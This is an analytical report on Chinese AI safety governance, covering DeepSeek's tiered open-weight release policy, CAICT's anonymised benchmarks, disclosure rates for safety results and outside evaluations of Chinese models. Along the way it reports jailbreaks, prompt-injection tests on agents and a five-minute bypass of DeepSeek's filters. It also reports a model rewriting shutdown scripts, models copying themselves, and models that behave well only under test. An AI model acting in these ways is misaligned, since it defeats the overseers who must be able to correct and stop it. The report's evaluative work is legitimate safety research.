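For each of the four areas, testers assess, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Phoenix Technology's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) describes these tests as evaluations of capability, propensity and the effectiveness of mitigations.

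DeepSeek also commits to assessing risks during training, at deployment and at major version updates. If safety results worsen or fluctuate unexpectedly, it should trace the cause and respond, for example by changing the training data or improving its detection systems.

For open-weight releases, testers have to repeat their tests without the hosted service's guardrails. Guancha, Liu and Zhao all say this is required for every model DeepSeek plans to release openly, while Cheng lists it among the conditions for the middle tier. The broader version makes more sense, because every downloaded model lacks those guardrails, whatever its tier. A week earlier, Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 had shown how much difference those guardrails can make.

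**Thresholds.** DeepSeek assigns each model a tier by comparing it with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models, two groups that change over time. It makes this comparison separately for each risk area, so a model's overall ranking doesn't determine its tier.

- **L1:** the model is below the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek can offer it as a service and release the weights after the applicable safety assessment.
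- **L2:** the model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but is below the frontier group. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis and strictly apply its safeguards, with priority for those that still work after release. It must also consider a staged release and get explicit approval from its AI ethics committee.
- **L3:** the model matches or exceeds the frontier reference. DeepSeek can't release the weights unless a red-line analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has recorded that margin internally.

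Guancha reported that DeepSeek draws on version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework for its red-line analysis, with five types of red line across the four risk areas, and describes the risks using E-T-C analysis. DeepSeek then has to estimate how likely and severe each harm is. According to Cheng, it must also record the uncertainty and its sources, as well as the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk.

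If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't release the model. It can pause, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability.

DeepSeek says it will continue to release model weights openly, and that doing so helps research, allows outside inspection and lets users keep control of their data. But it now requires separate approvals for the hosted service and for the weights, so a model approved as a service won't automatically become downloadable.

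The best safeguards for an open model are those whose effects remain in its weights, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, but even these may not survive determined modification. DeepSeek will also use licence terms that cover the listed harms, though these probably won't discourage someone already planning a serious crime. After release, the company is to follow public reports and research about the model and receive complaints through a published contact, which at best would help it improve the next model.

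The ethics committee oversees the policy, receives risk assessments and reports of major incidents, and must approve the release of weights at L2 and above. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can also invite outside experts.

This chain of responsibility is clearer than the December 2024 commitments require, but it is entirely internal. Several members presumably work on releasing products, and Liu questioned how well companies will enforce their own promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

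DeepSeek promises a model card with every general-purpose model and a technical report where appropriate. Much of the required content is ordinary product information, including the model's architecture, size, licence, intended uses, limitations and training data. More importantly, DeepSeek must state that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results (including any external ones), and give the main conclusions and the reasons for release.

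DeepSeek has promised to publish safety results for its releases by launch day, at least in summary form. If it does so consistently, it will be a big improvement on usual practice among Chinese developers, who rarely publish safety results that early.

However, the promise applies only when DeepSeek releases a model. If the company cancels a launch because tests show that the model is too dangerous, there will be no model card, and the public may never learn about the most worrying result. DeepSeek could still publish a warning, but none of the detailed press accounts describes a duty to do so.

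### What is missing from the summary

The document summarizes an internal policy whose full rules remain private. The detailed Chinese press accounts also don't name the reference models or benchmarks DeepSeek will use, which makes it hard for an outsider to check a tier. They don't give a number for the safety margin at L3, which Cheng identifies as one of the main things DeepSeek still has to work out.

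A score near the boundary could also make a model hard to classify. Suppose the strongest open model scores 62 on a biological test and DeepSeek's new model scores 61, with an error of three points either way. The new model might be L1 or L2, and its level determines whether the ethics committee has to approve its release. None of these accounts includes a rule for such cases.

A company also has some incentive to accept a low score. Weak testing can make a model look less capable than it is, and so can a scorer who mistakes refusal for inability. Testing without guardrails doesn't fully solve this, because it removes the service's filters but leaves the refusals the model learned in training. Someone who later trains those refusals out may find that a model DeepSeek released as L1 is L2.

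Another weakness is that the tiers concern the two public channels, not DeepSeek's own use of a model before release. A model could cause loss-of-control problems while writing code or running experiments inside the company. The assessments during training may catch some of these problems. The press accounts don't describe a tier at which DeepSeek must stop training a model or using it internally, whereas the Shanghai framework can require a halt to development for a model in its red zone.

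### An absolute line and a moving one

| | Shanghai framework | DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended user | Any developer | DeepSeek |
| Main threshold | Yellow and red lines for each risk | Comparison with other models, then red-line analysis at L2 and L3 |
| Lowest level | Routine deployment and monitoring | Service and open weights after normal assessment |
| Highest level | Suspend deployment, development or both | No open weights without a recorded safety margin |
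| Open weights | Part of the deployment environment | Separate approval and tests without service guardrails |
| Who decides | Whoever applies it | DeepSeek, with committee approval for open weights at L2 and above |

The frameworks differ most in what triggers a close look at a model. Under the Shanghai framework, the trigger is how much harm the model could enable in a particular setting. DeepSeek first checks whether other available models are already better, and considers the red lines only if its own model reaches L2.

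There is a reasonable case for DeepSeek's approach. If a more dangerous model is already available to download, keeping a weaker one private may do little to stop an attacker. Running a full red-line analysis on every small model would also be wasteful. Finally, it is relatively easy to compare a model with existing ones, while nobody knows exactly how much biological uplift should count as intolerable.

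Comparing a new model with the strongest open model is a problem because the open model may itself be too dangerous. In the worked example, releasing the weights put the hypothetical DeepSeek model in the red zone. If another company had already released an open model slightly better at biology, the same DeepSeek model would be L1, and DeepSeek could release it without a red-line analysis, even though it would help a novice just as much.

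The boundary also moves when a competitor releases a model. If a DeepSeek model scores 60, the best open model scores 55 and the frontier reference scores 70, the DeepSeek model is L2. If a competitor then releases an open model that scores 62, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1. Successive developers who reason this way could each add a little to what is already available, until the total risk is much higher than any of them would have accepted at the start.

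DeepSeek seems aware of this problem, since its risk estimates have to include a model's cumulative contribution, which is a good requirement. But as Cheng describes the procedure, a model's tier determines how the company handles its release, and it isn't clear that a high cumulative contribution could move an L1 model into a stricter tier.

If DeepSeek compared V4 Pro 0813 with the best open models, as Concordia AI did, the model would probably be L1 throughout and need neither red-line analysis nor the ethics committee's approval. Its tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts would then be considered only in the normal safety assessment, unless DeepSeek also counts tendencies when it assigns the tier. Cheng describes L1 as lower "risk", which could include tendencies, while Liu describes it as lower capability.

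## CAICT's tests and their anonymised results

CAICT, a government-linked tester, has run the AI Safety Benchmark since April 2024. CAICT asks models from several companies the same questions, whereas DeepSeek's policy relies on tests that the company runs or commissions itself. CAICT publishes some of the benchmark results, but usually without revealing which model got which score.

CAICT deserves some credit for keeping its benchmark going. In summer 2025, ChinAI's *Abandoned?* revisited three Chinese safety benchmarks launched in 2023 and 2024. CAICT was still releasing new results every quarter, but the benchmarking group SuperCLUE had not updated its safety test since January 2024, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University had not updated theirs since December 2023.

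### How the benchmark works

Companies take part voluntarily. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited them to register their models and scheduled the tests for June and July. ChinAI reported that CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise results.

CAICT runs the benchmark with the AIIA and more than 30 other organisations. In its January 2026 governance report, CAICT said the test bank had over a million items and more than 20 attack methods. CAICT groups the items under red lines, data security and social ethics, and divides these three categories into over 30 types of safety problem. "Red lines" here are mostly limits on what a model may output under Chinese rules, not the Shanghai framework's thresholds for intolerable harm.

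In tests of this kind, a plain item is a request the model should refuse, and an attack item is the same request in disguise. One common attack method is prompt injection, which hides an instruction inside text that the model has to process. Testers measure how often the model responds harmfully to each type of item, and the difference between the two rates shows how much the attacks increase harmful output.

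Even with a million items, a model's overall score depends heavily on how many items cover each topic. If 1% of the items concerned weapons and a model failed all of them, it could still score 99% overall. CAICT's report gives the headings and the totals but not the number of items under each heading.

### From content to code

The first round, in April 2024, mainly tested content safety. CAICT hosts the benchmark on a platform named Fangsheng. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality" among the things the platform checks.

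Two categories in that first round were more unusual. One was an inclination to be "anti-human". ChinAI translates the other as "appeal for power", while *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives "appeals for rights". The usual Chinese words for "power" and "rights" sound identical and differ by one character, which may explain the disagreement. The difference matters because a chatbot that asks for legal rights is much less worrying than one that seeks power. In either case, CAICT was apparently examining what the models wrote. A model can write about wanting power without trying to get it, and one that did pursue it might have good reason not to mention it.

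By the last quarter of 2024, CAICT was testing safeguards by running prompt injection and other attacks against seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The nine included DeepSeek-VL-Chat, but because CAICT anonymised the results, outsiders could not tell how that model performed.

The next update, published on 8 May 2025, covered only hallucination. CAICT divides hallucinations into answers that conflict with the facts and answers that conflict with what the user supplied. Its January 2026 report put hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal ones. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* noted that all 15 models in the published results exceeded 10%, with a wide range between them. CAICT's January text does not name the models at the bottom of that range.

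### The July 2025 coding tests

CAICT's most striking results concern models that write code. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 models from three companies: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. As ChinAI reported, CAICT sorted them into four levels:

- controllable risk: one model
- low risk: three models
- medium risk: nine models
- high risk: two models

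Eleven of the 15 models were at medium risk or worse, a fairly poor result for three of China's most important developers.

CAICT later described a test set for coding models that is probably the one behind these ratings. Its staff built risky samples from fragments of code in real open-source projects, then used prompt attacks to turn the samples into malicious instructions. The set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 attack methods. If the items were spread evenly, each of the 1,638 possible combinations would have about nine. The full set is large enough for an overall rating, but nine items would show little about, for example, one attack method used on one function in Python.

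If this was the test set, a high-risk rating probably means that a model followed malicious programming requests too often when testers disguised them. The test would then mostly measure safeguards, and it wouldn't show that the two high-risk models were the best at hacking.

ChinAI reprinted the two high-risk models' results on the individual tests, but its commentary doesn't name the models or explain where CAICT drew the boundary between medium and high risk.

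Only four of the 15 models were rated in the two levels below medium risk. Alibaba had nine models in the test, so at least five of them must have been medium or high risk. The published totals don't establish a similar minimum for the other two companies, because all four GLM models or both DeepSeek models could have been among those four.

The totals don't show which companies made the two high-risk models. Both could be from the same company (Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek), or they could come from two different companies. If every model had an equal chance of being high-risk, Alibaba would be the most likely source of at least one, but only because it had the most models in the test, which isn't evidence that Qwen was worse.

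The published results are therefore only partly anonymous. The three companies share the embarrassment, and a programmer who uses one of their models can't find out whether it is one of the two to avoid. All three companies release open-weight models, so old versions can stay in use long after the developer has replaced them.

### The November 2025 report

Four months later, CAICT published a 40-page research report on AI safety and security that recaps some of its earlier tests. ChinAI translated it and picked out several findings.

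CAICT's clearest result is for a named model, the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. CAICT and Ant Group tested it and found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working before answering. The working can contain material that the final answer leaves out, which a filter that checks only the answer will miss. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk".

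The 6% figure is hard to interpret without the questions. It might be quite a good result if the testers mostly asked provocative questions, but a very bad one if they asked about ordinary topics such as savings accounts. The interpretation also depends on what CAICT counts as sensitive, which can include political material under Chinese content rules. The finding is useful to a company that has to filter R1's output in China, but it has little to do with whether R1 is dangerous.

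The report also includes the 200% rise in harmful output from an unnamed domestic reasoning model released in 2025. A 200% rise means that the rate tripled. It could have gone from 1% to 3%, which might be a minor weakness, or from 30% to 90%, which would mean the safeguards had almost completely failed. Readers can infer only that the starting rate was at most a third, since a tripled rate can't exceed 100%.

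It is unclear what CAICT compared. The most natural reading is that testers measured the same model with and without attacks. But ChinAI mentions the figure just after discussing CAICT's 2024 tests of safeguards, and its wording would also fit a comparison with older models. If the model's name were known, someone could run a similar test to see which reading is more plausible.

In a third result in the report, researchers at Peking University found that some prompts could make DeepSeek R1 reason endlessly. One was the harmless-looking phrase "The distance between two paths in a tree", and random characters could have the same effect. An attacker could therefore send very short messages to a service running the model and use up a lot of its computing power.

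That finding is much easier to use than the 200% figure, although it is arguably less serious. Anyone with a copy of R1 could type in the phrase and see what happened. DeepSeek and its critics could repeat the test after a fix.

### What outsiders can't do without names

The most obvious drawback of anonymous results is that readers can't compare companies. A buyer can't choose a supplier by knowing that two of 15 coding models are high risk, and a company with a safe model gets no public advantage over one with a dangerous model. A good score can still help in private sales if the company shows it to customers.

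Anonymity also makes CAICT's results harder to compare with those of other institutions. In its January 2026 report, CAICT complained that such comparisons were difficult because the industry had no agreed test methods, datasets or metrics, a problem that also exists outside China. If two institutions tested the same model and published its name, a researcher could at least look at why their results differed. Researchers can't do this with CAICT's scores because it doesn't name the models.

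Anonymising the results makes them nearly impossible to replicate, because an outsider would need the model's name and version, the prompts, the attack settings and the rules for judging an answer. CAICT might have a good reason to keep some of its prompts private, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. But because it also hides which models it tested, outsiders cannot check the results.

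Other testers do name Chinese models. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) reported significant safety problems in the DeepSeek series in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. They work for China Unicom, a state-owned telecom company, so state ownership alone doesn't prevent researchers from publishing unflattering results about a named Chinese developer.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has gone further, comparing Zhipu's GLM-5.2 by name with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on its own software-engineering benchmark. It also published 95% confidence intervals for its comparison of American and Chinese models, along with appendices on its methods. Naming the model gives Zhipu, or anyone else, a specific result to dispute, though it doesn't make the test neutral, and the US government has an obvious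 interest in the outcome.

Anonymised results also make fixes very hard to track. If CAICT tested coding models again and found none at high risk, the developers of the two worst models might have fixed them or withdrawn them from the test. Withdrawal would reduce the share of high-risk models from two in 15 to zero in 13 without making any model safer, but the published totals would show no high-risk models in either case.

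CAICT may know the answer privately. It is building a database of AI vulnerabilities, with a procedure for security companies and independent researchers to report them. This could help developers fix problems, but CAICT's account of the database doesn't connect it to the models that did badly on the benchmark.

CAICT could partly remedy this without naming the models by giving each one a permanent code and using it in every round. Readers still wouldn't know who made Model 7, but they could see whether its successor had improved, or whether Model 7 no longer appeared in the results.

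### How registration and certificates shape the results

A company that expects to fail a voluntary test can choose not to take it. If it registers, it knows roughly when the tests will happen and can prepare, perhaps by training the model on similar questions. Some of that preparation would make the model safer for everyone, but some would only improve its results on CAICT's test.

Certificates filter the published results further because they show only passes. In a hypothetical case where 20 companies register and 12 earn a certificate, outsiders would see only the 12 passes if CAICT published nothing but the certificates. They couldn't distinguish the other eight companies from those that never registered, so they couldn't calculate a failure rate.

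CAICT also needs companies to keep taking part, and a company it publicly embarrassed one year might not return the next. Anonymity lets it publish bad results without losing participants. The July 2025 ratings are a decent argument for this approach, because they put 11 of 15 models at medium or high risk, and a testing body that only wanted to please the industry would be unlikely to announce that. Without anonymity, CAICT would quite possibly have published only named certificates and no bad results.

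It is less clear that CAICT needed the bargain in July 2025, since it could have downloaded open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and tested them without their cooperation. It is unclear from ChinAI's account whether the companies registered. If CAICT picked the models itself, the ratings are probably a better guide to Chinese coding models at the time than volunteers' results would be. They still leave out six of the nine main developers, including ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot.

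### The 2026 round

The plan for 2026 was broader than the July 2025 tests. ChinAI listed examples from five categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety of the AI itself | Coding models |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| AI applications | AI smartphones |
| AI used for safety and security | Automated safety and security tests with agents |
| AI infrastructure | "AI coding autonomy rate" |

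Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, often with access to software tools. CAICT put its test of agents under AI that people use to improve security, so the test may measure how well an agent works as a security tool. If so, a good result would be a reason to use the product, but it wouldn't show whether the agent stays within its instructions, which is what matters for loss of control.

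The "autonomy rate" is also ambiguous. It could mean the share of programming that an AI does without human help, which would be useful to know as companies hand more of their work to AI. But the Chinese word usually translated as "autonomous" (自主) can also mean self-reliant, and Chinese technology policy often uses it in that sense. The test may therefore measure how much of a system's code is home-grown. This reading is at least plausible because the test is listed under infrastructure.

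The smartphone tests have a more practical purpose. A phone assistant may be able to read messages or operate other apps, so a mistake can expose private data or trigger a payment.

ChinAI described the round at the registration stage, and the outcome remains unclear. The promise to publicise results doesn't show whether they will include names, since the results CAICT publicised in 2024 and 2025 were anonymised.

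### What the tests show about catastrophic misuse and loss of control

CAICT's tests so far show rather little about frontier risks. The coding tests are the most relevant, because a model that writes malicious code on request could help with a cyberattack. But an attacker also has to find a way into a real system, avoid detection and adapt when something fails, and a test built from code fragments doesn't measure whether a model can do all that. Testing models on a simulated network would be better, and so would having experts check whether the malicious code works.

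The tests of attacks on safeguards could also help readers assess the risk of severe misuse if CAICT reported the results by subject. A model whose filters fail to block insults may still block requests about pathogens, or the reverse, and a single rate of harmful output doesn't separate these cases.

For loss of control, CAICT has mainly relied on other people's experiments. Its January 2026 industry report cites a Fudan University team that tested 32 models and found that 11 could copy themselves. For shutdown and deception, the report uses the same American examples as CAICT's governance report, which contains none of CAICT's own results on any of these behaviours.

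In the governance report, CAICT recommended "autonomy tests" for models that appear to follow the rules while breaking them, and described several methods. Testers can confuse a model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, so that it can't behave well only when tested. They can disguise a test of dangerous abilities as a routine task. They can also monitor the model's written reasoning alongside its answers. CAICT credited these ideas to foreign groups, including Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI.

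In the same report, CAICT placed the AIIA benchmark under content safety. For tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, it gave METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, as examples. So at the start of 2026, CAICT didn't present its own benchmark as a test for catastrophic risk.

CAICT was already planning to change that. Version 2.0 of its benchmark framework has five parts: content, protection, applications, scenarios and "frontier". According to Concordia AI, the version released in February 2026 was the first to include frontier risk. The "frontier" heading could cover anything from a few questions about dangerous chemicals to a full set of experiments on deception, so CAICT would need to specify which tests it ran for the results to be useful.

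## How often developers publish safety results

The SemiAnalysis article *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* (Mark Chen, Dylan Patel and a colleague, 8 October 2026) counts how often nine Chinese developers published safety results under their own names. It sorts a sample of 857 releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 into four groups.

| What the public could find | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
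| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A claim about safety without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| A mention only in press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

A more generous count would include the middle two groups, but that would only raise the total to 44 releases, or 5.1%.

These figures measure disclosure, which some of the press coverage confused with testing. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (2026) relayed Reuters' story under the headline *Reuters: китайские ИИ-гиганты скрывают правду о тестах безопасности* ("Reuters: Chinese AI giants are hiding the truth about safety tests"), which implies that the companies had run the tests. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian cybersecurity news site, used the headline *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* ("Cheaper, meaner and no whining") and added that China had thrown out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley, which would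 probably lead readers to conclude that the companies had not run them. Either could be true of the 813 releases with no disclosure.

Some of the 813 models had almost certainly gone through the content safety assessment required for public chatbots, so the share of releases with no safety test at all is lower than 94.9%. This count is not enough to work out how much lower.

### What counted as a result

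SemiAnalysis counted disclosures that gave a specific result for a named model. According to ПРАЙМ, the result could concern harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

This definition covers a broad range of test subjects, so a company that published only a toxicity score would get the same credit as one that published a full set of biological and cyber tests. It also has no minimum standard for the test, so a single refusal rate would count as much as a long report that explains its methods.

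It is much stricter about identifying the model. CAICT's July 2025 ratings of 15 coding models wouldn't qualify, because readers can't match a rating to a model. The commitments, frameworks and team structures that companies have described since December 2024 wouldn't qualify either, because they aren't test results.

Because the definition is so broad, 31 is an upper limit on the number of releases in the sample with a published dangerous-capability evaluation, and the real number is probably much smaller. SecurityLab reported that of the nine documents available by launch, only four described behavioural safety and three covered cyber or biological capabilities. Z.ai came closest to a proper assessment of such capabilities with GLM-5.3.

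Three releases out of 857 is about one in 286. According to ПРАЙМ, no major Chinese developer had yet released a frontier model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do publish results from such tests.

That statement needs an update because Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, published in late November, covered all three risks. However, an outside group rather than DeepSeek wrote it, and it came out well after the model. If "0813" stands for 13 August, the model was released within the period SemiAnalysis covered, and the assessment followed more than three months later.

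### Results that come after launch

SecurityLab reported nine results that were available by launch and 16 that came later, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. The timing of the other six is unclear.

A six-week delay in testing matters less for a model that stays on the company's servers, because the company can add a filter or replace the model if the test finds a problem. With an open-weight release, people may already have spent those six weeks downloading and modifying the model.

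After 349 days, the company has probably released a successor. The result can still help researchers compare generations of models, but it comes too late for most people who had to decide whether to use the earlier model.

### The split by developer

The five start-ups published results more often than the four large internet companies:

| Developer | Releases | With a result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
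| Alibaba | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
| Tencent | 133 | 1 | 0.8% |
| ByteDance | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| Baidu | 49 | 1 | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| All nine | 857 | 31 | 3.6% |

The start-ups made 37% of the releases but published 65% of the safety results. The large companies together published safety results for 11 of their 540 releases, or 2.0%.

The counts are too small to rank the large companies against each other. Baidu's rate is more than twice Tencent's, but each has only one result. One more document with a safety result would raise Baidu's rate to 4.1%, or Tencent's to 1.5%. The start-ups' total of 20 results is more reliable, although one or two of the five companies might account for most of them.

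### Would a count of flagship models look better?

Counting every model release probably understates how often developers publish safety results for their flagship models, perhaps by a lot. A developer often releases a model in several sizes, plus versions adapted for programming or images, and each can count as a separate release. If a company releases a flagship with seven smaller versions and publishes safety results only for the flagship, it has results for one release in eight, or 12.5%, but for 100% of its flagships.

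Alibaba is the obvious suspect here, because its Qwen family comes in so many sizes. But leaving Alibaba out hardly changes the overall rate:

(31 − 7) ÷ (857 − 238) = 24 ÷ 619 = 3.9%

Excluding Alibaba makes little difference because its own rate, 2.9%, is close to the average. But the other eight companies may also have released many minor versions, so we can't infer the rate for flagship models from this calculation.

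Suppose, as an illustration, that each of the nine developers had released five flagships since 2021, or 45 in total, and that every published result belonged to a different flagship, which is the most favourable case. Then 31 of the 45 flagships (69%) would have a result of some kind. Only nine (20%) would have had one by launch, and three (7%) would have had one by launch that covered cyber or biological capabilities.

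Choosing a different denominator can raise the 3.6% figure considerably, but launch-day safety results would still be rare, since nine companies published only nine in total in more than five years.

Reasoning models give a rough estimate of the rate for flagships, because many recent flagships are reasoning models. SecurityLab reported that 93% of the reasoning models had no published result. The remaining 7% or so is roughly double the overall rate but still very low. The category may also include small models, so the flagship rate could be higher.

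Arguably, small models should count too, because people can run them on ordinary computers and a smaller version doesn't necessarily refuse the same requests as the flagship. But the flagship matters most for the most severe dangers, since it is usually the first to reach a new level of capability. A developer with a limited budget for biological testing would be right to spend it on the flagship.

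At least five of the nine developers have had a result published for at least one of their models. These are Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and at least one of the start-ups.

According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic reported in a May 2026 essay that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. The later count of at least five in nine is not clear evidence of progress, because the two counts cover different sets of companies and may define a result differently. Anthropic also competes with these labs, and in the essay it calls a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI.

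SemiAnalysis's 3.6% also lacks a proper American comparison, and it would be wrong to assume that the American figure is 100%. Google and Meta have released families of small models too, and a count of all their releases since 2021 would presumably include many without their own safety results. ПРАЙМ relays a comparison of frontier models, in which the American companies' reports cover risks that the Chinese companies' reports mostly left out.

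The overall rate will rise slowly even if Chinese developers begin publishing safety results more often. The nine developers already have 826 releases without a result, so they would need to publish results for each of their next 61 releases to bring the rate up to 10%. That would take roughly five months at their average pace since 2021 of about 150 releases a year. Counting new releases separately would better show whether the system cards of late 2026 have changed anything.

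### Two indices that score companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by Stanford and other universities, avoids the problem of minor versions by scoring each company on its flagship model. It awards up to 100 points for disclosure on topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the model, so safety tests are only part of the score.

The December 2025 edition covered Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. The average score across all companies fell to about 40, from 58 in 2024, though some of the questions and companies had also changed. Two American companies, xAI and Midjourney, scored lowest, with 14 points each. Poor overall transparency is therefore not limited to Chinese developers, even if they publish fewer tests of dangerous capabilities.

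The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded eight companies on their safety practices as well as their openness, using evidence up to 8 November. Alibaba Cloud came last and DeepSeek second to last, as reported in Newswav's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* and NBC News' *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says*.

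DeepSeek scored low partly because of what it hadn't published. NBC News mentioned that it lacked a safety framework and a public whistleblowing policy. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy summary would have addressed the missing framework, at least while it was online.

The national difference was less clear in the section on existential safety, which concerns plans for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control. No company scored above a D in that section. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai received Fs, and Newswav reported that Meta and xAI did too.

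The institute's latest edition, from Summer 2026, credited five companies with fuller, updated safety frameworks. Four were American, and the fifth, Google DeepMind, was American-owned. The edition covers much more than testing, and Axios reported that it also discussed the growing military use of commercial AI, so an overall grade is a poor substitute for a count of published test results.

The grades also depend on who awards them. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its reviewers, who include the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, share significant concerns about advanced AI. Those concerns may well be justified, but a panel less worried about extinction might have given some companies better grades on the same evidence.

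Neither index can fully account for private tests. Companies can describe unpublished work in the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, but if a company doesn't answer, the reviewers have to grade it on the public record, so careful private testing will add very little to its grade.

### What outsiders found

Outsiders can test many Chinese models because the developers release the weights. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its first big evaluation of DeepSeek models in autumn 2025. In one test using a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, a figure gu-log repeats from Anthropic's essay. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%.

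CAISI also tested the models as agents by planting malicious instructions in material they had to read during a task. Agents based on R1-0528 were about 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as those based on the American models. A company could use that result when deciding whether to let R1-0528 handle its email.

Both are safeguard tests, so they don't measure how useful the model's answers would have been to a criminal. The gap with the American models also depends partly on the choice of jailbreak. A model already trained against that technique would do well on this test and might do worse on another. Still, the difference between 94% and 8% is too large to attribute to one prompt without some evidence.

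DeepSeek could have run a similar test before release. The test would have needed only a list of harmful requests, a known jailbreak and a way to score the answers. A serious biological evaluation takes far more resources. It is unknown whether DeepSeek ran such a test privately.

CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is less relevant to severe risks. It mainly covered the model's capabilities and its censorship of political subjects, which was heavier in Chinese than in English. The censorship results fall under content safety.

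CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on AI chips and promotes American industry. This gives it an institutional reason to publish findings that make Chinese models look weak or unsafe, and it chose the comparison models. Its results are therefore worth checking. Because R1-0528 has open weights, a Chinese laboratory that doubted the 94% figure could download the model and run its own test with several jailbreaks.

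Researchers at state-owned China Unicom also found significant safety problems when they tested DeepSeek models in Chinese. Their tests differed from CAISI's, so their results don't confirm its percentage, but they make it harder to attribute the whole finding to American bias.

DeepSeek has responded to concerns about jailbreaks by saying it solved the problem with a "risk control system", according to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. The group got past the safeguards on DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running, in about five minutes. It contrasted this with tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which some models took up to seven hours to jailbreak.

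That contrast is a bit unfair because seven hours was the time for the most resistant models and the two groups ran different tests. The British institute also anonymised the models it tested, much as CAICT does.

DeepSeek's defence has some merit for its hosted service, since guardrails helped a later model a lot in Concordia AI's tests, but the defence doesn't apply to downloaded copies.

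## What company safety documents contain

Chinese developers rarely publish safety results, but a few documents contain much more than a refusal rate. The most detailed come from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Tencent. Moonshot and Alibaba have announced safety measures for recent flagship models. Press coverage often confuses such announcements with reports of test results.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025 without any safety results. It published some that September, in the supplement to its paper on R1 in the journal Nature. Nature's editors wrote that DeepSeek had added the safety section after reviewers asked about testing, so peer review was probably part of the reason DeepSeek published the results.

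DeepSeek's own staff tested R1 with six public safety benchmarks and an in-house set of questions about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. They also tested it in 50 languages and tried to jailbreak it. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate, roughly level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when the model ran with the filters from DeepSeek's hosted service.

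The comparison with and without filters is the most useful part for people who download R1. But the tests covered safeguards and content safety, not dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek acknowledged in the paper that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more practical. It didn't test how far a novice would get with such a plan.

### GLM-5.3 and its staged release

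Zhipu published an evaluation note for GLM-5.3 and released the model's weights in stages in September 2026. The note covered cyber or biological capabilities. It probably left out at least one of cyber, biological and loss-of-control tests, most likely loss of control, because ПРАЙМ reported that no major Chinese developer had published all three together by October.

Zhipu also seems to have relied on its own testers. In the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) described Tencent as the first major Chinese AI company to include independent third-party evaluations of frontier risks in a system card, and that card came out two months after Zhipu's release.

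According to Thorbecke, Zhipu carried out "security reviews" before it released the weights. She doesn't describe the reviews or give any results. The phrase may be a translation of *anquan*, in which case it could cover anything from the security of the company's servers to whether the model will help with a cyberattack.

GLM-5.3 was apparently in use before the September release, because Tencent had compared one of its own models with GLM-5.3 by late August, presumably through Zhipu's hosted service. Offering the service first is sensible for an open-weight developer because the developer can watch how people misuse the model and fix problems while it still controls every copy.

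A staged release is a safety check only if a bad result can stop the next stage. If Zhipu had fixed the dates in advance, the stages would have given it more time to find problems without committing it to act on them. Thorbecke's account doesn't include a condition for moving from one stage to the next.

### Tencent's August preview

Tencent's record changed a lot within three months. On 28 August 2026, the company released the weights of Hy4 preview, an early version of its new flagship model (Tencent, 2026). The model has 770 billion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people modify and redistribute it freely.

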